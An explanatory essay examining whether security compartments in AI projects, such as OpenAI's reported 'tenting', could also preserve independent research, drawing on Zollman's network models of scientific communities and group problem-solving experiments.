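# Whether security compartments in AI projects can double as independent research teams

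## Security compartments in AI projects and the argument that they preserve independent research

Compartmentalization divides a project's secrets among its staff so that each person learns only what their job requires. It is meant to limit what a spy, a thief or an indiscreet employee can expose. Intelligence services and weapons programmes have worked this way for generations, and some of the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have adopted parts of the practice.

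Dividing the staff may also change the research, because people who cannot see each other's work cannot copy it. A divided project might keep several approaches going where an open one would settle early on a favourite, and it might catch mistakes that a united team would miss. This possible side benefit matters less while several companies compete, because if one company chooses a wrong approach, its rivals may have chosen a different one. It would matter a great deal in a single national or international AI project, an idea some writers on AI policy have worked out in detail. Such a project would have no rivals, at least among friendly countries, and would probably be more secretive than any AI company is now.

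### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments in an invented project

Suppose a government sets up a project called Larch, with sixty staff, to build one large AI model. Before anyone starts work, investigators look into their finances, foreign contacts and past jobs, and an official decides whether to give them a clearance, which means trusting them with secrets up to a certain level. All sixty hold the same clearance, so if clearance were the only rule, they could all read everything.

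Larch therefore adds a need-to-know rule, under which people get only the information their job requires, whatever their clearance. Mara, who filters the text that goes into the model, needs to know where the text comes from but not how the network is designed. To avoid arguing over every file, the security office sorts Larch's secrets into six bodies and admits ten people to each. A group cleared for one body of secret information and barred from the others is called a compartment. If Mara later moves to network design, the security office reads her in, meaning it formally admits her to that compartment. At Larch this takes a briefing, a signature and a new line on an access list.

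Suppose each of Larch's 60 employees has, independently of the others, a 1 per cent chance of passing secrets to an outsider. If everyone knows all six bodies of information, any given one stays safe with probability 0.99^60, or about 55 per cent. If only ten people know it, the probability is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. Compartments don't change the 45 per cent chance that Larch employs at least one leaker, but they mean that a single leaker exposes a sixth of its secrets instead of all of them.

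None of this settles how the security office should divide the work. It might give Larch's six compartments six different jobs, or it might ask two of them the same question, such as how to tell when the model is lying, and keep each from seeing the other's methods. Those two would be parallel teams, meaning teams assigned the same question, whose answers can therefore disagree. The two layouts may be about equally good for security, but the difference for research is large because Larch gets a second opinion only where it has parallel teams.

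### What compartments protect, and from whom

The most valuable item in an AI project is the model's weights, the numerical values that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. But a large model's weights fill a file far too large to memorise, and researchers can do a lot of work with a model without holding a copy. A company can therefore guard weights largely with technical controls. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps internal systems offline unless somebody explicitly approves a connection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

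Training methods and architectures, the internal designs of the models, are harder to protect because they are ideas, and an employee can leave with them. In the 2023 podcast interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had kept its designs from leaking. Amodei described "compute multipliers", improvements that make training more efficient and so have the same effect as more computers. He said Anthropic told only those who needed to know about a given multiplier, so that very few people could leak all of them, though more could leak one. He compared this to the practice of intelligence agencies and resistance cells, and added that some of the secrets amounted to "a one line equation". Asked about the weights, he conceded that a state which made stealing them its top priority would succeed. The interview is old,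 from when Anthropic had about 150 employees, but Amodei clearly explained why an AI company would want compartments. He defended them there only as a guard against leaks and claimed no benefit for research.

Model architectures remain among the most sensitive secrets. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, an October 2026 article on the dismissal of three safety researchers, describes model designs as one of OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets. It also reports a deal in which Anthropic gives staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except about "model architectures", which it considered to have a high risk of leaking.

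So compartments mainly protect ideas, which complicates the hope that they will improve research. To check another team's reasoning, a team would need to see the very methods and designs that compartments hide best.

The companies worry about theft by foreign governments, commercial rivals and their own staff, and these categories overlap. A Reuters investigation that The Indian Express carried in November 2026 lists several cases. In January a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI material on behalf of China. In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to the report, he had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. In an earlier case, in 2023, an outsider broke into OpenAI's systems and took details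 about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only the chat channels open to the whole company. Compartments reduce the amount of material that every employee can read, and therefore what an intruder can read after stealing one employee's login.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that AI companies also fear that outside evaluators who work inside one laboratory could carry its secrets to a competitor. One of its sources said that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks can overlap with what the company regards as crucial intellectual property.

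### What OpenAI does in practice

The best-documented compartments at an AI company are OpenAI's. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing several unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI had begun developing internal projects under a system called "tenting". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarizes that report, says that only people given access to a project could see its information, and that the restrictions covered code, data and conversations between teams. The main example was o1, which OpenAI developed in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, staff could discuss it in shared office space only if everyone in the conversation had access, and others had to keep quiet or go elsewhere. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds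 that, depending on the project, the system separated even senior staff from one another.

Employees complained that the rules made collaboration across teams harder and slowed development, and some found them close to unworkable. One told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", but said that things had since improved, with more people given access to what they needed and kept out of the rest. The first version of tenting was a crude form of need-to-know, which OpenAI refined under pressure from employees. All these accounts go back to one newspaper article with anonymous sources, so their agreement doesn't make the article more reliable.

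OpenAI began tightening security in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Tenting would not have stopped that, since distillation requires only access to the finished product. OpenAI denied that it was reacting to any particular incident.

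The Reuters investigation of November 2026 makes OpenAI look far less compartmentalized. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that it stored most of its code in a single repository, a "monorepo", and that anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The monorepo's density may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now read through that much material. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the monorepo. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither the weights nor the critical details of its models.

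The two reports are compatible. OpenAI could tightly restrict access to a few projects, including o1, and leave most of its code open to most of its engineers. That seems the most likely reading, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the important research is restricted. If so, OpenAI is a poor test of what a fully compartmented AI project would be like. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts employees and fosters the creativity that leads to breakthroughs. This partly explains the reluctance to add more compartments. Speed is another reason. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

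If the companies are right that openness helps creativity, compartments reduce the supply of new ideas, which weakens the argument that they preserve independent research. But an open culture also makes recruiting easier and work faster, so the companies' preference for it is weak evidence about which arrangement produces better research. A project that wants parallel work might also get it through loose management instead of compartments. In calv.info's *Reflections on OpenAI*, the engineer Calvin French-Owen writes that unrelated teams at the company often converged on the same ideas, and that at one point three or four prototypes of Codex, its coding tool, were in circulation. OpenAI did have internal barriers at the time. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* relays his description of information split among chat workspaces with layers of permissions.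 Still, he attributes the duplication to a loosely managed culture in which people simply started building things, not to secrecy.

### Why a single project raises the question

Much of the debate about merging AI companies concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines what would change if Western AGI development were combined into a single project. Rivalry between companies would largely disappear, although teams inside the project might still race each other. So would some benefits of rivalry, such as the incentives to scrutinise competitors' systems and publish safety research. Fewer people would have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. Having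 fewer projects might also slow innovation.

A merger would therefore remove the variety of approaches that independent companies now provide, along with the outsiders who want to find fault. Compartments might replace some of the variety, but fault-finding would be harder to replace because people in one compartment are not allowed to look at another's work.

Forethought expects a single project to have better defences, with government help and fewer separate systems to protect, but also to attract more serious attacks, and earlier. A larger project would also have more people and buildings through which attackers could get in. By the Larch arithmetic, if each person has a 1 per cent chance of being a leaker, increasing the staff from sixty to 600 raises the probability of at least one leaker from 45 per cent to more than 99 per cent. A merged project would therefore almost have to assume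 that it had a leaker, and compartments are the standard remedy. Forethought considers it very unclear whether projects should merge at all, but leans against it, mainly because one project would concentrate too much power.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to reduce the dangers of centralized development if the United States pursues it, but takes no position on whether it should. She cites a finding by the research institute RAND that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined states without government help. That is one reason a government might step in, and a government that did so for security would be unlikely to run an open laboratory.

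The most concrete international design is Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which takes the satellite organisation Intelsat as its model. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Members would ban the largest training runs outside the project (the draft treaty sets the threshold at 10^27 arithmetic operations), giving it at least a short-term monopoly. One stated advantage is that the weights would be easier to secure. Staff would have to accept "arduous infosec measures", and the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members so that no single government held the whole. Dividing the weights would still leave researchers free to talk to each other, which is another sign that protecting weights and separating scientists are different tasks. The project could hire one company or several to do the development. If it hired several,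 some of the earlier variety in research might survive the merger even without compartments. The author describes the plan as tentative and has become more hesitant about it since writing it.

Secrecy could reduce the number of researchers involved even without a merger. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that AI companies will tighten their internal silos until only a few teams, plus leadership and security staff, know what the newest systems can do. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether those systems were trustworthy. The paper recommends openness, including giving at least ten thousand outside researchers access to the models a company uses internally. Those who think security rules this out have a reason to ask whether a closed project could be organized so that its teams can disagree with one another.

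### The argument in four premises

The argument that security compartments could meet this need is a reconstruction. It combines formal work on scientific communities with the history of secret projects, and in full it runs like this:

1. Limiting communication keeps more approaches alive (the exploration premise).
2. Compartments separate teams that work on the same question (the same-problem premise).
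3. The separated teams differ enough to make different mistakes (the independence premise).
4. Somebody eventually compares the results and can act on them (the comparison premise).

The argument's conclusion is that dividing staff for security also gives a project independent research, with several approaches pursued at once and a better chance of catching errors.

Suppose twenty people at Larch are choosing between two methods for detecting lies in a model, and the worse method happens to do well in the first few tests. If all twenty see those tests, they may all switch to it, leaving nobody to discover that the other method is better. If a security compartment boundary divides them into two groups of ten, the misleading result reaches only one group. This illustrates the exploration premise, whose best-known support is a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. In that model, scientists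 who hear less from each other can end up with the better method more reliably. The benefit depends on transient diversity, a period in which a group pursues several approaches before it settles on one.

But the wall preserves independent research only if it divides the lie-detection group. If it instead separates lie detection from data filtering, as it would in a Larch with six separate jobs, it keeps apart people who work on different problems and would never have given competing answers. All twenty lie-detection researchers still follow the same early tests. The premise that walls separate people working on the same problem is therefore a claim about where security officers draw their lines, and the record of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is more relevant to it than any model.

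Having two groups work on one question would not be enough either. If both trained under the same professors and rely on the same flawed test cases, they would make the same mistakes despite the wall between them. The independence premise requires independent errors, meaning that one team being wrong does not make another more likely to be wrong. If the two groups reach different answers, Larch gains nothing until somebody notices. That requires cross-checking, which means comparing one team's results or methods with another's to find errors. The person who does this must be read in to both compartments and have the authority to stop or redirect the work.

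The exploration premise favours less communication between teams, but the comparison premise requires some. Both premises could be met if the teams worked apart for a time and compared results afterwards, or if one reviewer saw both teams' work while each team saw only its own. But need-to-know discourages both arrangements, and a security office has no reason of its own to set up either one.

All four premises have to hold, at least roughly, so the argument is weaker than any one of them suggests. Someone who gave each premise a 70 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give all four together about 24 per cent. In practice the premises can be partly true, as a project could have parallel teams on some questions and not on others.

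The closest thing to a published defence of this argument is a recommendation by Hastings-Woodhouse. Because nobody yet knows which approach to AI safety will work, she advises a centralized project to give each research agenda its own team. Like the argument for compartments, her proposal seeks variety within a project that has no rivals, but her teams would meet regularly to discuss results and could merge if one direction looked especially promising. The variety would come from how managers assign the work, so it would not require security barriers between the teams.

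## How limiting communication can help a group find the better method

Zollman's model, the best-known support for the exploration premise, is a computer simulation of scientists choosing between two methods. He borrowed the set-up from a 1998 paper by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal on how people learn from their neighbours.

### Why a group that drops the better method never goes back

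Suppose a gambler has two slot machines. He knows how often the first one pays out. The second may pay out slightly more or slightly less often, and he can only find out by playing it. Statisticians call this a two-armed bandit problem. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman replaced the gambler with a group of scientists, and the machines with a familiar research method and a new one.

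In every round, each scientist uses the method she currently thinks better and counts her successes. She also sees the results of her neighbours, the colleagues she is linked to. She then revises her opinion of the new method by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She never uses a method she considers inferior just to learn more about it. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, defends this assumption by pointing out that science rewards present success with jobs and grants, and that each scientist would rather leave the exploring to someone else.

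Under these rules, a group that wrongly abandons a better new method never returns to it. Only people who use the new method produce evidence about it, so once everyone has gone back to the familiar method, whose success rate they already know, they see nothing that could change their minds. A group that wrongly adopts a worse method corrects its mistake, because it keeps seeing the method fail.

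Zollman gives the example of four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment beats the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two try it. The treatment is in fact better, but both get a discouraging result. Such a result has a 40 per cent chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60 per cent chance if it is worse, so the chance that both would get one was 16 per cent. Once all four have heard both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 0.46, and nobody uses the treatment again, though none of them has reasoned badly. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her estimate would have been about 0.56 and she would have tried the treatment once more.

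The group could still recover if it got evidence about the treatment from outside, but a single AI project would have no rivals to supply it.

### Three teams at Larch

In the 2009 version of the model, scientists can differ in how sure they are of their opinions. Zollman represents each opinion by a beta distribution, a curve over all the success rates a method might have. Two numbers, α and β, set the shape of the curve and work like a running tally of successes and failures. The scientist's estimate of the success rate is α/(α+β). After n trials with s successes, the estimate becomes (α+s)/(α+β+n).

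Suppose three teams, Ash, Birch and Cedar, face Larch's choice between two lie-detection methods. Method A is known to work half the time. Method B works 60 per cent of the time, but none of the teams knows that. Each team starts with α = 3 and β = 2 for method B, as if it had already seen three successes and two failures, so it estimates B's success rate at 3/5, or 0.6. All three therefore try B, running five trials each. Birch and Cedar each get three successes, while Ash, by bad luck, gets none.

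If the teams share everything, each adds six successes in fifteen trials to its tally. Their estimate for method B falls to 9/20, or 0.45, which is worse than method A, so all three abandon B for good. If they share nothing, Birch and Cedar each estimate 6/10, or 0.6, and continue with B. Ash estimates 3/10, or 0.3, and stops for good unless somebody tells it what the others found.

I picked those results to make the point, so to speak, but the general odds are easy to work out.

 

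This example assumes that a team whose estimate is exactly 0.5 keeps its current method. A group that shares everything drops B after the first round if it sees six or fewer successes in fifteen trials, which happens about 9.5 per cent of the time. A team working alone drops B if it sees fewer than two successes in five trials, which happens 8.7 per cent of the time. All three separate teams drop B in only about one in 1,500 cases.

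But the chance that at least one separate team drops B is 24 per cent. Separation makes it very unlikely that every team will drop B, but any one of them still might, and that team would need other teams' results to change its mind. Suppose Birch and Cedar each run another twenty trials, get twelve successes, and then show Ash everything. Ash's estimate rises to 33/60, or 0.55, and it goes back to B. Without those results, Ash would keep using the worse method indefinitely.

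Zollman's sparse groups lie between full sharing and silence. Suppose Ash talks to Birch and Birch talks to Cedar, but Ash and Cedar never talk. The estimates after the first round are then as follows:

| Team and its successes in five trials | All results shared | Nothing shared | Ash linked to Birch, Birch to Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash (0) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Birch (3) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
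| Cedar (3) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the linked chain, Ash and Birch give up on B, while Cedar, which has not heard about Ash's failure, continues with B. If Cedar goes on getting three successes in every five trials, Birch's estimate passes 0.5 after three more rounds and Birch returns to B. Four rounds later Ash does too. The group has found the better method, though slowly. This result also depended on Ash's position in the chain, which was a matter of luck. If Ash had been in the middle, both of the others would have heard about its failure, and all three would have dropped B.

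### Slower groups that are right more often

Bala and Goyal had already found that a single well-connected source can do this kind of damage. In their model, each person in an infinitely long line sees only the results of the neighbours on either side. Under mild assumptions, the group is certain to settle on the better option. If everyone can also see the results of a "royal family", this is no longer certain, because a run of bad luck in the royal family can mislead everyone at once.

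Zollman tested whether the same thing happens in small groups. He compared a ring, in which everyone has two neighbours; a wheel, which is a ring plus one member linked to everyone; and a complete network, in which everyone is linked to everyone else. The new method was better in every simulation. Across 10,000 runs of each arrangement, groups in a ring found it most often and groups in a complete network least often, at every group size he tried. When groups in a complete network succeeded, they were much faster.

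He then tried every possible network of three to six people. The best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and less dense networks succeeded more often. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any link would have split the group in two. The five fastest were missing at most three of the possible links. The gain in reliability was fairly modest, though. Groups of six succeeded in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of runs, depending on the network, while the average time they took varied several-fold.

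Sparsely connected groups did better because unlucky results reached fewer people. After disappointing results with the new method, four times as many people abandoned it in a fully connected group of six as in the most reliable group of that size. When only one person was still using the new method, she was almost three times as likely to give it up in the next round in the fully connected group than in the other.

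These figures cover only cases in which the new method is better. When the old method is better, every group ends up with it, and having fewer links only delays agreement. A research project doesn't know in advance which case it is in. If most of its new ideas are bad, as new ideas tend to be, limiting communication will delay agreement far more often than it helps the project find a better method.

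In the 2009 paper, Zollman repeats the experiment with beta distributions and with two methods whose success rates, 50 and 49.9 per cent, are both uncertain. The ring again beat the wheel, and the wheel beat the complete network. He illustrates the problem with the history of peptic ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported that no bacteria could live in the human stomach. Most researchers then abandoned the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it decades later and won a Nobel Prize for it. Zollman suggests that the theory might have been accepted sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study.

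The ulcer story doesn't fit the model very well. In the model, a misleading result comes from bad luck, which a second team is unlikely to share. Palmer used a stain that shows this bacterium poorly, so a second team using the same stain would probably have made the same mistake, however isolated it was.

Strong initial opinions also slow people down. Zollman gave some of his scientists very strong opinions by drawing their starting values of α and β from much wider ranges. When the largest possible value was 1,000, the sparse networks still did better. At around 3,000 the three networks performed almost equally, and beyond that the complete network was clearly the best. Stubborn scientists don't abandon a method after a few bad results, so they don't need to be shielded from each other's unlucky results. But they need a lot of evidence to change their minds, and too little of it reaches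 them in a sparse network. Many of those groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

Zollman concludes that either limited information or stubbornness can help a group, but that the two together are worse than either alone. A compartmented project could easily have both. Its teams would hear little from each other, and a team that has spent years in secret on one approach may well be attached to it. The diversity of approaches would then stop being transient.

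### Where the advantage disappears

Zollman claimed that the three networks rank in the same order whatever values the model uses. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested this by running the simulations over a much wider range of values, again with at least 10,000 runs for each setting. The order never reversed, but over most of the range the results showed no difference between the networks.

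In Zollman's 2007 simulations, the familiar method succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. Rosenstock and colleagues kept the group of ten and the 1,000 trials per round, but raised the new method's success rate. When that rate was 51 per cent, the ring's advantage over the complete network was less than two percentage points. At 52.5 per cent and above, the ring had no advantage, because both networks almost always found the better method.

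The reason is the amount of noise in each result. With 1,000 trials, chance typically moves an observed success rate by about 1.6 percentage points, so a true advantage of 0.1 points is very hard to detect, while one of 2.5 points is easy to detect. The Larch example has a much larger true advantage, ten points, but with only five trials, chance typically moves the result by about 22. The benefit of limiting communication depends on how large the advantage is relative to the noise. Consistent with this, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the benefit of sparse networks grew when each scientist ran fewer trials per round.

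Larger groups have less need to limit communication because they collect more data. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in all of them. The ring thus avoided an error in fewer than one run in a hundred, but it took about a hundred times as long, averaging 1,977 rounds compared with 20 for the complete network.

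Results also depend on how often scientists explore on their own. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman built a related model in which each scientist sometimes tries the method she thinks worse. When Rosenstock and colleagues ran it with scientists who did so 5 per cent of the time, the ring did better, but at 35 per cent the complete network did. People who explore anyway don't need limits on communication, and they gain from seeing everyone else's results. Here too, the difference between the networks shrank as the better method became easier to recognise.

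In the models, limited communication helps small groups that have little data and must choose between methods of nearly equal quality. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. They think the models show an effect that might occur in real science, but they doubt that anyone knows which real communities resemble the modeled groups that benefit. They would rather advise that scientists be more stubborn or more exploratory, or that groups require more evidence before accepting or rejecting a theory.

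Some AI research probably falls in the range where separation helps. A few teams that can each run only a handful of large training runs have small samples and noisy results. A team that can test two methods on thousands of examples in an afternoon doesn't have that problem, and would gain nothing from communicating less with other teams. The delay might also matter less to a project without rivals than to a company in a race. But these are guesses about where real projects would fall in the model, and the simulations can't confirm them.

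### Other ways to keep approaches alive

Zollman, in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a 2025 survey of the field, accepts that diversity matters only when the problem is hard. He lists several social arrangements that maintain it, including sparse networks, strong initial opinions and groups that ignore each other, but warns that many have serious drawbacks. All of them delay agreement, and some are likely to leave the community permanently divided. He adds that experiments with people broadly support the models' large-scale predictions. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues more broadly that many apparently different aids to group problem-solving, including noisy communication and individual inertia, work in the same way.

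If the benefit comes from transient diversity, regardless of how it is produced, a project can choose the method with the fewest drawbacks. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, compare several methods and conclude that limiting communication is generally a poor choice. It slows learning even on easy problems, where it brings little benefit, and it can leave part of the community attached to a bad theory. They also question how anyone would do it in practice, other than by holding fewer conferences or publishing journals more slowly. A secret project doesn't have this practical problem, because its security office can order limits on communication, but the other two objections still apply.

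Wu and O'Connor would rather have somebody coordinate the exploration. A gambler can do well by mostly playing the machine that looks best and occasionally trying the other. A scientific community could do the same if a few laboratories always worked on the less promising options and told everyone what they found. Universities can't easily arrange this because academics choose their own topics. Wu and O'Connor therefore suggest that funding bodies reserve some money for unpopular approaches, perhaps awarding it by lottery when experts disagree about which ones deserve it. They also recommend promoting the work of marginalized researchers and requiring companies to share their research.

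The main obstacle they describe hardly exists in a single AI project, because its managers can assign two people to the unpopular method and let them see everything the others are doing. This is close to Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal to give each safety agenda its own team, and it weakens the case for using compartments for the same purpose. The managers would still have to judge which unlikely ideas deserve staff. Wu and O'Connor also point out that in academic science, people who work on such ideas take a risk with their careers and may need compensation.

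Groups can also change how their members respond to what they hear. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) describes work by Barkoczi and Galesic in which groups did best when the network and its members' copying habits counteracted each other. For example, a well-connected group could do very well if its members followed the majority instead of quickly copying whoever was currently ahead. Copying only part of a neighbour's solution also preserved variety.

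Another option is to filter the messages. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) simulated artificial agents that searched together and exchanged their beliefs. When they did so frequently, they converged quickly, often on a wrong hypothesis. When they sent a message only if it contained enough new information, they sent 98 per cent fewer messages, succeeded more often and kept more variety during the search, although the successful searches took longer. This supports the exploration premise, since less communication helped. But the filter selected messages by how much they would teach the recipient, whereas need-to-know selects them by whether the recipient's job requires them, and would block an important result as readily as a trivial one.

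Wu and O'Connor do see a use for temporary isolation. The Event Horizon Telescope project, which produced images of a black hole, had four teams work separately on the imaging. Each team used its own method and tested it on practice data before making an image from the real observations. The teams met to compare images only after finishing them, and the similarity gave them more confidence in the result. Wu and O'Connor note that this benefit differs from the one in the bandit models, where isolation keeps rival theories alive. The four teams were checking one result in four ways, and somebody had planned the comparison from the start.

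### Few links, but not none

None of this work shows that teams do best when they hear nothing from each other. Zollman recommends limiting information when accuracy matters most, but adds that the network must not become disconnected. His most reliable groups had very few links, but a result could still reach every member. The person who kept using the better method eventually persuaded her neighbours, and they persuaded theirs. If the group had split into two disconnected parts, a part that dropped the method would have had no way to get it back.

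Later simulations support this. In *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), which ran each network 10,000 times, only the complete network ever settled on the wrong answer, and only in isolated cases on the harder problems. But the randomly generated networks also performed worse than others, because many of them were split into unconnected pieces. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) uses only random networks in which every scientist has some path to every other, so its results can't show how completely separate teams would perform.

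The kind of information scientists share also matters. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated scientists choosing between two theories of combustion. The older theory held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and the newer one that they take up oxygen. Eight of the scientists saw only how much gas a burning material absorbed, which both theories predicted equally well. The other eight saw the material gain weight, which favoured oxygen. When the two groups shared only what they expected to observe under each theory, the first group kept favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

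These scientists receive their evidence whatever they believe, so they can't fall into the bandit trap. The result still matters for a project that lets its compartments exchange technical figures but not their opinions of each other's approaches, because one compartment could keep using a method that another already had good reason to reject. Strict need-to-know would block both the figures and the opinions. It would cut the last few links that Zollman's most reliable groups depended on, and leave a team like Ash with no way to learn that it had given up too early.

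## How much separation helps and when it starts to hurt

Ash was stuck because nobody told it what the other teams had found. Larch could fix that without opening everything to everyone, since it has at least four options for sharing results. Under full sharing, every team sees all the others' results as they come in. Under sparse sharing, each team sees only a few others' results, as in Zollman's ring. Under periodic sharing, the teams work apart for a while, look at everyone's results, and separate again. Under no sharing, they never see each other's results.

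Under a strict need-to-know rule, researchers share everything within their compartment and nothing outside it, even when two compartments are both working on lie detection. A researcher read in to two compartments connects them, but the rules forbid her to pass on what she learns. The directors may see every team's results, but this helps the teams only if the directors send something back down. Periodic sharing is unlikely to happen by accident, because the need-to-know rule doesn't expire, and a team that didn't need a result in January usually won't need it in June.

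### Three people and twenty-five cities

*How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) offers the most direct comparison of full, periodic and no sharing. In the experiment, people were put in groups of three, and each person had to find the shortest route that visited all 25 cities on a map and returned to the start. Small improvements aren't enough to find that route, because any small change would make many mediocre routes longer even though a much shorter one exists.

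Each person had 17 attempts at a map, of at most 50 seconds each. In some groups, members saw one another's latest routes and their lengths every round. In others they saw them only every third round, and in the rest they never did. In a second set of trials, the software also let people reload their own best route with one click.

| | Constant sharing | Every third round | No sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
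| Trials in which the group found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes the group tried, on average | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Trials in which the group found the shortest route, with one-click reloading | 39.1% | 39.3% | 38.1% |

Without reloading, constant sharing did worst at finding the shortest route. The gap between periodic sharing and no sharing was small enough to be chance. Periodic sharing clearly beat no sharing only on the average route, where it did about as well as constant sharing. People who worked entirely alone had nobody to learn from and were more likely to get stuck on a poor route.

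Periodic sharing also helped whoever had the shortest route. She had no better route to copy, but she improved most in the rounds when she saw the others' routes after a break. Their routes were longer but contained good stretches that hers lacked. Under constant sharing, the three routes had usually become too similar for her to learn much from the others.

Complete separation did about as well as periodic sharing at getting at least one team to the best answer, which is good news for compartments if a project needs only one team to find it. But someone still has to recognise the best answer. That was easy in the experiment because the screen displayed the length of every route. Lie detectors have no comparable measure, since one that scores well may miss the lies that nobody thought to test.

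In the reloading trials, people could return to their best route. They explored less, and all three arrangements found the shortest route about equally often, so the breaks did little to help groups find the best answer. These trials are arguably the more realistic ones, because real research teams normally keep their best work.

### When better-connected groups win

In an earlier experiment, groups did better when news spread faster. In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search a desert map for hidden oil over 15 rounds. Each player saw where three others had searched and what they had found. The experiment compared eight networks that differed in efficiency, meaning how quickly news could travel through the whole group. *Copy or collaborate?*, a 2025 simulation study of group problem-solving, quotes Mason and Watts's conclusion that "efficient networks perform unambiguously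 better than inefficient networks".

Mason and Watts varied how news travelled between players, but not how many others each player could see. Their experiment is evidence against networks that spread news slowly, but it compared only different kinds of sparse sharing. It didn't test full sharing or the complete separation that strict compartments would produce.

The oil game also made it easy for a group to recover from settling too early. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, point out that a player stuck on a mediocre oil field could jump to any other place on the map in a single move. They argue that technology doesn't usually work like this, because inventions build on earlier ones, and a group that has gone far down one path finds it hard to start again on another.

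Their own experiment included this kind of commitment. Players started with six ingredients and combined them three at a time to try to make a virtual remedy. Certain combinations unlocked a new ingredient on one of two paths, A or B, and each new ingredient made better remedies possible. After the third step on either path, players could advance only by combining the third ingredient from path A with the third from path B. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students took part, in groups of six.

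Each player had 72 trials. In half of the groups, all six players saw one another's remedies after every trial. The other groups were divided into three pairs. Players in these groups saw only their partner's remedies, but from the 36th trial on, members occasionally visited another pair. The fully connected groups did better at first, but none of the twelve reached the end of both paths. Seven of the twelve divided groups did, and all seven then combined the two paths.

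In the fully connected groups, players quickly adopted one another's discoveries, so whoever found a good ingredient first set the direction for everyone. Once a group had refined its remedies along path A, the first steps along path B looked like a waste of trials. On average, these groups made their best remedy after only 35 trials.

The five divided groups that failed also matter for compartments. Three failed because all three pairs happened to choose the same path, so the visits brought nothing new. If each pair had tossed a coin, we would expect this in a quarter of the groups, or three out of twelve. The other two failed because contact came too soon. Their pairs started on different paths, but after a visit the pairs with the worse remedies switched to the better path, and nobody finished the other one.

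Derex and Boyd didn't test pairs that had no contact with each other. Such pairs would probably have done badly, because a pair that was far along one path would have had as little reason as a fully connected group to go back and start on the other.

### The task decides how much contact a group needs

Much of the disagreement between these studies makes sense given their different tasks. Zollman's scientists choose between rival methods, so separation limits the damage from bad luck, and contact can come later. Route-finding and oil prospecting are searches on a rugged landscape, one with many peaks, where a searcher who only climbs can end up on a low one. How much separation helps seems to depend on how hard it is to leave a low peak, which was easy for the oil prospectors and hard for people redrawing a route through 25 cities. In the remedy game, separation helped players produce partial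 solutions, but somebody had to combine them.

A single AI project would face all three kinds of problem. Deciding which of two lie-detection methods to adopt is a choice between rivals. Tuning a training recipe is closer to a rugged search, because each setting affects the others. A finished safety system might need one team's detector and another team's method of correcting the model, and the teams could not combine them while working separately.

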